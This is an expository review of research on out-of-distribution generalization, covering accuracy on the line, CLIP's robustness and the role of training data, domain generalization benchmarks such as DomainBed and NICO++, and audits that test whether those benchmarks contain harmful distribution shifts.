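Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that one cause of a negative relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy is training models until they memorize incorrect labels. They used a version of FMoW in which the region of the world is spuriously correlated with the label, added label noise with a probability of one half, and trained more than 400 networks. The relation was negative among networks that fit every noisy training label, and positive when the labels were clean. It was also positive, though weaker, among networks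 that didn't fully fit the noisy labels because of early stopping, stronger regularization or smaller size.

On Colored MNIST, accuracy before and after the shift was also positively related across models when label noise was low and negatively related when it was high. The spurious correlation alone wasn't enough to make the relationship negative.

This happens because features that truly indicate the label can't help a model memorize an incorrect one. The model has to use irrelevant features instead, and a shift in those features can then change its predictions. Suppose a classifier gives each irrelevant feature a weight of 0.1, and the shift moves each one by an average of 0.5 in the direction that lowers the score. With 25 irrelevant features, the score falls by 1.25 on average, so an input with a score of 2 usually stays on the correct side of zero. With 100, the score falls by 5 and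 the prediction changes.

In a simulation with one useful feature, 299 irrelevant ones and 20% label noise, larger training sets raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy. The larger sets contained more incorrect labels, and the classifier used more irrelevant features to fit them.

Sanyal and colleagues' model differs from Miller and colleagues' mainly in the direction of the shift. Sanyal and colleagues assume that changes in the irrelevant features tend to push the score in the same harmful direction. If each feature were equally likely to move the score up or down, the changes would mostly cancel, and the classifier would stay near the line. They argue that the shift doesn't have to match the worst direction exactly, and in their simulations the relation is negative when the shift is within 45 degrees of it. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a randomly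 chosen direction would almost never be that close, so the assumption is plausible only when something pushes the shift that way, such as a spurious correlation that weakens or reverses. Noise as heavy as in the FMoW experiment is also unusual in carefully labeled benchmarks, though less so in data collected automatically from the web.

### Newer tests, including language models

Recent results on images are also mixed. *CNS-Bench* (2025) finds that accuracy before and after the shift is correlated when image changes grow gradually more severe, and attributes larger models' greater robustness to their higher in-distribution accuracy. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) finds that in-distribution accuracy best predicts accuracy on corrupted images. But models with similar in-distribution accuracy can perform very differently under shifts that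 change the classes themselves.

For language models, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared losses instead of accuracies. Across more than 6,000 checkpoints, the loss on test tasks followed the loss on general text along a smooth curve:

test loss ≈ K (validation loss − E)^κ + E′

Here E and E′ are the lowest losses that models pretrained on a given dataset can reach on the two kinds of data, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the model's size, context length or optimizer settings had almost no effect on the curve, and changing the architecture had little effect. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially. Two Llama models of the same size had the same average validation loss, 3.58, but the one pretrained on the web collection C4 had an average test loss of 4.78, while the one pretrained on FineWeb-Edu had 4.04. Mamba, a very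 different kind of network, had a validation loss of 3.61 and a test loss of 4.75 when pretrained on C4, almost the same as the Llama model pretrained on C4.

The result closely resembles accuracy on the line but doesn't test it directly, because the test tasks, such as multiple-choice science questions, aren't shifted versions of the validation text. The models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained themselves also had only about 400 million parameters.

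Other studies of language models find less regular patterns. A survey, *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), describes BOSS benchmark results in which the relation varies between a line, a line with a bend, and a V shape. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reports that performance explains 92.4% of the variation in robustness, but it defines robustness as giving consistent answers when the configuration changes, not as accuracy on new data. Much of that relation may come from differences between easy and hard tasks. On the IMDB dataset of film reviews, all the models scored between 95% and 97%, yet their robustness ranged from 81% to 94%.

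*Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares pairs of vision-language models whose accuracy before the shift differs by at most one point. In each pair, the model whose reasoning steps were better grounded in the images lost 4 to 7% less accuracy after the shift. The study covers only eight models on three benchmarks, so it is early evidence that something other than accuracy before a shift helps predict accuracy after it.

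Even a model that is clearly above the line for one shift may not be above it for another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They tested checkpoints from each training run on seven other datasets and measured how far each accuracy was above or below the value predicted from in-distribution accuracy, a measure closely related to effective robustness. These differences were positively correlated for some pairs of datasets and negatively correlated for others, and the relationship for a given pair could differ between models.

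Some of this inconsistency is probably noise. One OPT model trained on the SNLI dataset scored 86.0% on the similar MNLI dataset but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing would score 50%, and small differences near chance mean little. Still, the results don't support assuming that a method with high effective robustness on one benchmark will have it on another.

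## Experiments that vary training data and pretraining

When models' accuracy after a distribution shift is plotted against their accuracy before it, most fall near a line, and few are far above it. The clearest exception is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. ImageNet models usually lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while CLIP loses about 6. CLIP's training used no domain labels and no penalty for differences between domains, so something else about the training must explain the smaller loss.

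### Five possible causes of CLIP's robustness

CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together with a *contrastive loss*, which pulls each image's features toward those of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the closest match. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their source, the captions, the prompts and the contrastive loss.

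To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 training images. This text includes the class name for 94% of the images. They trained one ResNet-50 on the captions with CLIP's method and another on the labels as an ordinary classifier. The two kinds of model fell roughly on the same line, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness. Starting from the text encoder of OpenAI's CLIP raised accuracy but not effective robustness, which is accuracy beyond what the line predicts.

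These models were not very accurate. The network trained on captions scored 31.5% on ImageNet and only 2.7% on sketches, so the experiment could hardly have revealed a benefit for sketches.

Fang and colleagues ran a second experiment on YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs that does make CLIP-style models more robust. They took a vision transformer pretrained on the images alone, searched the captions for the names of ImageNet classes, and kept the 1.7 million images whose captions matched exactly one class. They then fine-tuned the transformer on these images as an ordinary classifier. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, while a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. Both models kept about 53% of their ImageNet accuracy on the shifted test sets, although the classifier used language only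 as a source of labels.

Prompts and contrastive training didn't explain the robustness either. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, as mixing in random guesses would. Contrastive training on ImageNet images produced little or no effective robustness. The earlier experiments on the line had already ruled out training set size alone, which leaves the source of the images. Fang and colleagues conclude that captions help indirectly, by making it easy to assemble a diverse dataset without consistent class labels, but they don't identify which property of such a dataset matters.

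Captions may also improve robustness directly. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained CLIP models and ordinary classifiers on similar mixtures of photographs and drawings. Both became more robust as the mixture became more diverse, but CLIP was consistently more robust than the classifiers.

### Removing near-copies, then a whole style

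CLIP's training data, a large web collection, probably contains many sketches and paintings. If so, a test set of sketches is a new domain for an ImageNet model but not for CLIP.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether CLIP does well because its training images resemble the test images. They started with about 200 million images from a deduplicated version of LAION, a public dataset of captioned web images, and added the ImageNet training set. Then, for each sketch in the test set, they deleted every training image that resembled it more closely than any ImageNet photograph did, 8.3 million images in total. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the sketches, down from 50.2% before the deletion. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same ImageNet accuracy, would be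 expected to score about 14%, so the deleted images explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

That procedure left most other sketches in place, so an overlapping team tried to remove the whole style. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) labeled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural images, ambiguous images or *renditions*, meaning sketches, paintings and other pictures with simplified textures. They trained classifiers on most of these labels and set them so that about 98% of the images assigned to a style belonged to it. This produced a set of 57 million natural images and a set of 16 million renditions. The same classifiers found at least 11 million renditions in the data left over from the 2023 experiment.

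They then trained CLIP from scratch on four datasets of 57 million images each and tested it on versions of the usual test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong style.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Natural, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
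| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

CLIP was less than half as accurate on renditions when its training data contained none. The relative loss was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so more photographs of the same kind probably wouldn't remove it. Putting back only the clear renditions was enough to restore the accuracy, even though the filter had also discarded many ambiguous images that might have mattered.

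On ObjectNet, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A, which consist mostly of photographs, the model trained only on natural images still had the same effective robustness as models trained on all kinds of LAION images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues write that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization", which fits the results for renditions but not for these test sets. Coverage could still explain these results, since web photographs may include more of the odd angles and cluttered backgrounds found in ObjectNet. Testing that would require a classifier for odd angles, and the 2023 paper had already warned that some test sets don't correspond to a cleanly separable domain.

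Photographs also did something for renditions. Models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them.

### Which images help with an unseen style

Kempf and colleagues trained CLIP on smaller datasets, where they could control which classes appeared in which styles. They started with captioned images that were almost all photographs, added selected styles from DomainNet, and kept the total size similar. They always tested CLIP on recognizing sketches of the same set of classes.

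| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5 |
| Sketches of other classes in the test's answer options | 19.2 |
| Sketches of classes outside the answer options | 27.1 |
| Four other styles, no sketches | 30.1 |
| Four other styles, and sketches of other answer options | 28.1 |
| Four other styles, and sketches of classes outside the options | 36.9 |
| Four other styles, and sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3 |

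Adding clip art, paintings, infographics and quick drawings to the training photographs raised accuracy on sketches by 10.6 points. This is domain generalization in the strict sense, because the added data contained no sketches. The gain closed 43% of the gap between training on photographs alone and training on sketches of the tested classes.

Training on sketches of only some of the possible answers could slightly lower accuracy. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut of predicting one of those classes for any sketch. Accuracy rose by 8 to 9 points when the extra sketches came from classes that were not possible answers, which made the shortcut useless.

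Diversity did not help with every style, and DomainNet's quick drawings, which are crude outlines, were an exception. A model trained on all the styles correctly classified 50.7% of quick drawings from classes whose quick drawings were in its training data, but only 1.7% of those from other classes. Kempf and colleagues found that the features and circuits the network used for quick drawings overlapped less with those it used for other styles, so training on photographs and sketches of a class didn't help it recognize quick drawings of that class.

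### Splitting DomainBed by what CLIP already knows

Most recent domain generalization methods start from CLIP or a similar model and fine-tune it on the training domains. Their scores on DomainBed are much higher than scores from 2021, which could be due to better methods or better pretraining. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, tried to separate the two effects.

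They computed an *alignment score* for each test image before any fine-tuning:

alignment = cosine of the angle between the features of the image and the features of "a photo of a [correct class]"

Their *alignment hypothesis* is that a fine-tuned model will do well on images with high scores and only on those. When they grouped images from five datasets by score, accuracy after fine-tuning ranged from almost zero in the lowest groups to almost perfect in the highest. An image's similarity to its nearest neighbor in the pretraining data was a much weaker predictor of accuracy.

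Teterwak and colleagues then divided the test data. They discarded images with scores below 0.15, because too many had the wrong label, and images with scores above 0.4, which often contained the class name as text. They split the rest at 0.21, roughly where accuracy begins to climb. They trained every method on the complete training domains. The table gives average accuracies, and its last row is for a model that also trained on images from the target domain.

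| Method | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CORAL | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| SWAD | 78.6 | 51.1 |
| MPA | 79.8 | 53.0 |
| MIRO | 81.7 | 52.4 |
| MIRO and MPA together | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Trained on the target too | 91.0 | 75.8 |

CLIPood, one of the newest methods, performs no better on the poorly aligned images than a combination of two older methods. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly exploit pretraining and fail to learn new features that generalize.

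Their figures support this only in part. Fine-tuning CLIP with CLIPood adds 5.7 points on the well-aligned images and 9.0 on the poorly aligned ones, so it helps more where the pretrained model was less accurate. The poorly aligned images are also harder in themselves, perhaps because the labeled object tends to be smaller. Even the model trained on the target domain scores 15 points lower on them, more than half of CLIPood's 28-point drop.

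TerraIncognita, the wildlife camera dataset, accounts for two thirds of the gap between CLIPood and the target-trained model on poorly aligned images. On its poorly aligned images, CLIPood scores 19.9% and the target-trained model scores 83.2%. On the other four datasets, the gap averages 7.6 points for poorly aligned images and 0.4 for well-aligned ones. The pattern that Teterwak and colleagues describe still holds without TerraIncognita, but it is weaker.

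The alignment hypothesis also provides limited evidence about pretraining coverage. The score uses the correct label, so a high score means that CLIP probably already recognized the image, and such images would be expected to stay easy. A low score doesn't show that the image's domain was missing from pretraining.

Fine-tuning with ERM made CLIP worse on both parts of the data, presumably by overwriting useful features. The methods that beat ERM average the model's weights during training (SWAD and MPA), keep its features close to the pretrained ones (MIRO), or do some of both (CLIPood). CORAL, the only method in the comparison that matches features across domains, scored below ERM. Teterwak and colleagues used the settings recommended by each method's inventors instead of tuning all methods equally, so better tuning might narrow the gap between ERM and the methods that beat it, as it did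 in the earlier work on ERM++.

### Fine-tuning on many spurious correlations

Fine-tuning data can also target shortcuts directly. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether fine-tuning a model on examples where many spurious correlations fail stops it from relying on other spurious correlations that weren't in those examples.

Yang and colleagues started with 11,225 questions about images that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human annotators picked out 194 errors that a spurious feature could explain, such as an umbrella that suggests rain in a sunny scene. For each error, an image generator made ten pictures with the feature and ten without. They kept the 124 cases in which the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

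On the 124 original images, none of 15 vision-language models beat the 40.7% expected from random guessing. The best scored 37.9%, while the same models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. Selecting questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly made these scores lower than they would be on a fair sample of misleading images.

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on some of the correlations and tested them on others.

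| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, unseen correlations | Qwen, ordinary questions | Llama, unseen correlations | Llama, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 81.2 | 41.6 | 73.4 |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4 | 79.8 | 48.8 | 71.2 |
| Original misleading images | 45.6 | 81.4 | 59.2 | 66.5 |
| Generated misleading images | 78.4 | 67.2 | 80.0 | 56.8 |
| Generated and ordinary | 64.8 | 74.5 | 71.2 | 64.7 |

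Training on the generated images roughly doubled accuracy on unseen correlations but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 to 17 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill, attending to the whole scene, and had needed shortcuts to do well on ordinary questions.

The model may have improved partly by learning to distrust the most tempting answer, which is wrong in every misleading example. Judging by the random-guess score, many questions have only two options, so rejecting the tempting one leaves the right one. The same habit would hurt on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually correct. It can't fully explain the results, because a model that always rejected its first choice would get at most a fifth of the ordinary questions right, and Qwen still got two thirds. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from looking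 at images more carefully. For Qwen, the original images brought a smaller gain without reducing accuracy on ordinary questions, though with only about 25 test questions per split, a gain of 10 points is not very precise.

### Coverage in language models and tables

It is harder to tell whether the training data cover the test data for language models, because few developers publish their training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied Olmo 3, whose training data are public. They searched the data for *semantic duplicates*, which pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They found at least one for every problem in the coding benchmark MBPP and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

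Spiesberger and colleagues then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the puzzles in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the unseen half, but not on a related benchmark of detective puzzles. When duplicates were as rare as in the real corpus, about 4 items in 10,000, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. The lack of transfer is weaker evidence than the gain because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the detective puzzles. The researchers found no duplicates of MuSR in the training data they searched, so their result shows how much such contamination could raise a score, not how much it has raised MuSR scores so far.

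Pretraining data seem to matter less for how tabular models cope with shifts. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares models pretrained on real, synthetic and mixed tables on three prediction tasks. Those pretrained on real tables performed best before and after the shift, but they had the largest average drop in area under the ROC curve, about 0.019. This would fit the earlier evidence that shifts in tables mostly change the relation between inputs and label.

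### Better generalization or a familiar test

These experiments can be read as showing that robustness comes mainly from data rather than algorithms, or that large datasets contain the test domain, so the models haven't generalized to anything new. Colored MNIST shows how both can be true. If images from the reversed domain make up more than about 13% of the training pool, color predicts the label less accurately than shape, and ERM learns the shape rule without any invariance penalty. The added data make the model robust, but the reversed domain is no longer unseen.

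Most of the evidence suggests that CLIP does well on renditions because its training data cover similar styles. When CLIP is trained on a random sample of LAION, about 22 of the 40 points it scores depend on non-photographic images. The training images don't have to match the test images closely, though. Deleting the closest matches to the test sketches lowered the score by only 5 points, and Kempf and colleagues found that adding other styles alone raised the score on sketches by almost 11 points. Diverse data do produce some generalization to new domains, but less than CLIP's scores on the standard test sets suggest.

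On either reading, the data had a much larger effect than the choice of algorithm. Replacing 13 million of 57 million training images raised accuracy on renditions by 23 points, while the best algorithm in DomainBed beat ERM by about one point. These figures come from different tests, so the comparison is only rough.

Which reading is right matters most for domains that are rare on the web. On all of TerraIncognita, CLIPood reaches 58.5%, compared with 92.4% for a model that also trained on images from the target camera. CLIP's success with sketches does not reliably predict how well it will do in such domains, and adding more web images may help little unless some of them resemble the target camera's images.

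## Audits of which shifts the benchmarks contain

Probably the best objection to the evidence in favor of ERM is that the popular benchmarks may contain few of the failures that the specialized methods were built to prevent. A method such as IRM gives up features that help in training, in case they fail later. If those features never fail on the benchmark, giving them up can only reduce accuracy. Several groups have investigated whether the benchmarks contain such failures by measuring the datasets as well as the algorithms.

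### New features and changed correlations

*OoD-Bench*, by Ye, Li and colleagues, distinguishes two ways a test set can differ from a training set. In a *diversity shift*, one set has features that the other lacks, such as snowy backgrounds that appear only at test time. In a *correlation shift*, both sets have the same features, but these go with different labels. For example, snow might appear mostly behind wolves in training and mostly behind dogs at test time.

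Let z stand for the features that don't determine the label, such as the background, and let p and q be the probability densities in training and test. S is the set of features that occur in only one of the two, and T is the set of features that occur in both. Then

diversity shift = ½ ∫ over S of |p(z) − q(z)| dz

correlation shift = ½ ∫ over T of √(p(z) q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz

Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either set.

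If 20% of test photographs show snow and no training photographs do, snow contributes ½ × 0.2 = 0.1 to the diversity shift. Colored MNIST has a correlation shift between its first training domain and its test domain. Each color makes up half the images in both domains, so the square root of the product of its two frequencies is 0.5. Of the red images, 80% have label 1 in training and 10% do at test, and the differences for the two labels add up to 1.4. Each color therefore contributes ½ × 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.35, for a correlation shift of 0.70. The diversity shift is zero because both colors appear in both domains.

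Real images don't come with a list of features, so Ye and colleagues train a network to predict which dataset an example came from, given the image and its label. The network needs the label because in some datasets, such as Colored MNIST, color is informative about the domain only in combination with the label. They then estimate each dataset's density in the network's feature space. Regions where one density is close to zero count toward diversity shift, and the rest count toward correlation shift.

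They checked the procedure on versions of Colored MNIST with known shifts. When they set the strength of the link between color and label to 0.1 in training and 0.9 at test, they measured a correlation shift of 0.67 and no diversity shift. If those settings are the shares of images whose color and label agree, the formula gives 0.8, so the measured value is somewhat low. When they instead colored the test digits blue, they measured a diversity shift of 0.93 and no correlation shift.

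### How algorithms rank on each kind of shift

Most of the datasets Ye and colleagues measured have mainly one kind of shift. In PACS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita and Camelyon17, it is diversity shift. In Colored MNIST, NICO (animals and vehicles photographed in different contexts) and a modified version of CelebA, it is correlation shift. ImageNetV2 looks almost the same as ImageNet to a person, but it has a noticeable correlation shift.

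This fits the objection so far, since IRM was designed for correlation shift and DomainBed's realistic datasets seem to have little of it. Ye and colleagues then compared ERM with 15 other algorithms, using DomainBed's tuning procedure and mostly a ResNet-18. On each dataset, an algorithm scored +1 if its accuracy was above ERM's error range, −1 if it was below, and 0 otherwise. The table shows the total scores for some of the algorithms.

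| Method | Diversity shift, four datasets | Correlation shift, three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| RSC | +2 | −1 |
| MMD | +2 | −1 |
| SagNet | +1 | −2 |
| ERM | 0 | 0 |
| CORAL | 0 | −1 |
| V-REx | −1 | +1 |
| GroupDRO | −1 | +1 |
| IRM | −1 | 0 |
| DANN | −2 | −3 |
| MLDG | −4 | −1 |

None of the 15 algorithms scored above ERM on both kinds of shift. Ye and colleagues think this may be one reason the algorithms looked no better than ERM in DomainBed, and they recommend testing every new algorithm on both.

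The scores are crude, though. CORAL earned a point on PACS for a lead of 0.1 percentage points. MMD's loss of 4.3 percentage points on TerraIncognita counts as a single −1, so it has one of the best scores on diversity shift even though its average accuracy is 0.8 percentage points below ERM's.

On correlation shift, the positive scores of V-REx and GroupDRO come entirely from Colored MNIST. V-REx beat ERM there by 26 points and IRM beat ERM by 30, but Ye and colleagues chose the models by their accuracy in the test domain. CelebA and NICO, which use real photographs, are a better test of the objection. In 30 comparisons with ERM on these two datasets, the other algorithm scored above ERM's error range once (RSC on NICO, by 2.2 points) and below it 15 times. Ye and colleagues conclude that current algorithms are still vulnerable to spurious correlations. The benchmarks may well lack correlation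 shift, but adding it doesn't make the specialized methods win.

### A different standard for a good benchmark

Zhang, He and colleagues, in *NICO++*, divide shifts in another way. *Covariate shift* is a change in which images occur, and *concept shift* is a change in how the same image should be labeled. Let f and g be the labeling rules in training and test. With unrestricted models and an error counted as 0 or 1, the measures are

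covariate shift = ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx

concept shift = the probability that f(x) ≠ g(x)

The probability of disagreement can differ between training and test images, so Zhang and colleagues report both the smaller and the larger value. They also prove that

test error ≥ larger concept shift − covariate shift − training error

No algorithm can overcome this limit, so they want a benchmark to have a large covariate shift, which makes it challenging, and a small concept shift, which makes it solvable.

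| Dataset | Covariate shift | Concept shift, smaller | Concept shift, larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| DomainNet | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| VLCS | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| OfficeHome | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| NICO++ | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

The concept shift figures probably count some failures to generalize as changes in the correct label. People would give the same label to a sketch of a horse and a photograph of one, so PACS should have almost no concept shift. But Zhang and colleagues estimate the labeling rules with networks trained on each domain, and a network trained on photographs will mislabel many sketches. The limit also suggests that the PACS figure is too high, since it implies a test error of at least 21% for a model with no training error, while ERM's average error in DomainBed was 14.5%.

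Colored MNIST would be a very poor benchmark by this standard. For every combination of shape and color, the most likely label in the pooled training data is not the most likely label in the test domain, so the concept shift is 1. Yet it is the standard example of the failure that IRM was meant to prevent. A benchmark can test for that failure and still have low concept shift if the image alone determines the label. For example, a cow on a beach is still a cow, so a benchmark can break the link between cows and pasture without changing how anyone would label a given image.

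The results on NICO++ give the objection little support. With two unseen surroundings at a time, ERM and IRM both averaged 77.4%, GroupDRO 77.5% and CORAL 78.6%. The best method, EoA, which combines several weight-averaged models, reached 79.2%, while a model trained on the target surroundings reached 89.3%.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which a background could be paired with one class in training and another at test. StableNet, which reweights the training examples to make features less dependent on one another, beat ERM by 3.2 points there, but by only 0.2 points in a version without these spurious correlations. This is what the objection predicts, though it is one method on one dataset.

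### When using a spurious feature does harm

Correlation shift, as Ye and colleagues define it, is the same whichever set is used for training. If color predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in training and 60% at test, the shift is 0.3. It is still 0.3 if the two sets are swapped, but then a model that relies on color does better at test than in training. A benchmark can therefore have a large correlation shift and still reward models that rely on shortcuts.

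*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* examines when a shift reveals that a model relies on spurious features. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) explains the idea with X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many images in one dataset showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis, and a model learned to rely on the tube. If the test X-rays also come from treated patients, this model scores very well. The benchmark is then *misspecified*, meaning that a model that uses every correlation in the training data still generalizes well. In a *well-specified* benchmark, a model that uses only the lung would do better than one that also uses the tube.

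How far does the correlation have to change? *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper from the same group, gives the condition in words: the spurious correlation must reverse, or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise. A small example shows how weak that is. Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let

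x₁ = y + noise, and x₂ = m·y + noise

where each noise term is independent and has a standard deviation of 1. The stable feature x₁ behaves the same everywhere. The spurious feature x₂ has m = 1 in training and some other m at test. A classifier that predicts the sign of x₁ + t·x₂ has an accuracy of

Φ( (1 + t·m) / √(1 + t²) )

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. The table gives accuracies for three classifiers.

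| Weight t on the spurious feature | Training, m = 1 | Test, m = 0.8 | Test, m = 0 | Test, m = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| 0.5 | 91.0 | 89.5 | 81.4 | 67.3 |
| 1 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.0 | 50.0 |

ERM would give t = 1, which beats ignoring the spurious feature as long as (1 + m)/√2 is greater than 1, or m is above about 0.41. The correlation doesn't have to reverse for ERM to lose. The exact threshold depends on how informative the stable feature is, but in models of this kind the spurious feature must always lose more than half its training strength before the best training classifier does worse than one that ignores it. Many natural shifts may be milder than that, and using the feature then helps ERM.

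The same table shows why accuracy on the line disappears. When m is 0.8, the classifiers with higher training accuracy also have higher test accuracy, but when m is 0 or −1, they have lower test accuracy. The paper proves that accuracy on the line can't hold when a shift meets the paper's conditions, and treats its presence as a sign that the benchmark is misspecified.

The theory covers all possible models, but an audit covers only the ones that somebody trained, so this inference needs some care. Suppose m is −0.5 at test and every model in the sample uses t = 1, but some add irrelevant noise to the score. The best model scores 92.1% in training and 63.8% at test. A model whose score has twice the variance gets 84.1% and 59.9%. The two accuracies rise together, although a classifier that ignored the spurious feature would score 84.1% on both sets. A rising line therefore doesn't rule out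 a harmful shift unless the models differ in how much they rely on the spurious feature. Teney and colleagues made a similar point about Camelyon17, where a narrow sample of models had hidden a pattern of test accuracy falling as training accuracy rose.

### Which datasets pass

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* audited datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and found that most of the leading ones still show accuracy on the line, and only a few are well specified. According to Stanford HAI, the researchers also applied their test to online comments in CivilComments and found that spurious correlations are a concern in text too.

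The reversed domain of Colored MNIST passes such an audit by construction, but the result still depends on the training domains. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that baseline methods still do much worse in the reversed domain than elsewhere after adding a training domain where color agrees with the label 70% of the time. If color agrees only 20% of the time in the added domain, most of the gap disappears. With equal amounts of data from each domain, this lowers color's accuracy on the training images to about 63%, below shape's 75%. ERM then gains no accuracy by using color instead of shape, so the split no longer tests whether a method can avoid relying on color.

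For future benchmarks, the audit recommends looking for natural interventions. A pandemic, for example, might change which patients a hospital scans, and therefore how their illnesses correlate with other features of the images.

### Searching for subsets where better models do worse

A test set could also contain harmful shifts that don't show up in its average score. Salaudeen, who also led the audit of misspecified benchmarks, worked with colleagues to develop a method called OODSelect to look for such shifts.

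They train hundreds or thousands of models on the training domains, with architectures from AlexNet to vision transformers, and record whether each model is right or wrong on each test example. They then look for a subset of a given size on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with in-distribution accuracy. There are far too many subsets to try them all, so they give each example a weight sᵢ between 0 and 1 and use gradient descent to minimize

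correlation + λ (subset size − Σᵢ sᵢ)²

They use 60% of the models for this search, 20% to choose its settings and the last 20% to measure the correlation on the chosen subset.

The table shows the largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The last column is the rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models and is less sensitive to outliers.

| Test set | Models | Correlation, full set | Largest subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
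|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital | 1,800 | 0.85 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 710 | 0.98 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, fifth hospital | 944 | 0.80 | 41% | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| VLCS, LabelMe photos | 4,200 | 0.95 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, fourth hospital | 944 | 0.99 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| TerraIncognita, one camera location | 2,980 | 0.89 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
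| PACS, sketches | 2,804 | 0.81 | 6% | −0.30 | +0.35 |

All seven full test sets show a strong positive correlation. Salaudeen and colleagues say that rank correlations lead to the same conclusions, but the rank correlation on the largest subset is positive for PACS and the fifth hospital of Camelyon17. There is strong evidence of a hidden reversal for chest X-rays and CivilComments, but almost none for PACS.

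### Would a search always find something?

With few models, a search for a subset of images on which a weaker model beats a stronger one would almost always succeed. Suppose model A is right on 80 of 100 images and model B on 70. Both are right on 58, only A on 22, only B on 12, and neither on 8. Without the 22 images that only A gets right, B leads on the other 78 by 90% to 74%, although the example involves no spurious correlation.

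The held-out models are the main protection against this. If the two models' errors were random, a new model as accurate as A would have no tendency to fail on those 12 images. The negative correlations hold for models that played no part in the search, so better models must share some weakness. For chest X-rays, the pattern was weaker but still present when the held-out models came from different architecture families. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that a subset with a negative correlation isn't guaranteed to exist, and the small subset in PACS supports this.

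In this example, only 12 of the 78 images in the subset favor the weaker model. The two models agree on the other 66, so the subset's size overstates how many images favor the weaker model. In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says the model that is best on average could be the worst for 6 to 75% of new data. That is true only of the average over each subset. It doesn't mean that better models misdiagnose three quarters of the patients, or even that they do worse on most of them.

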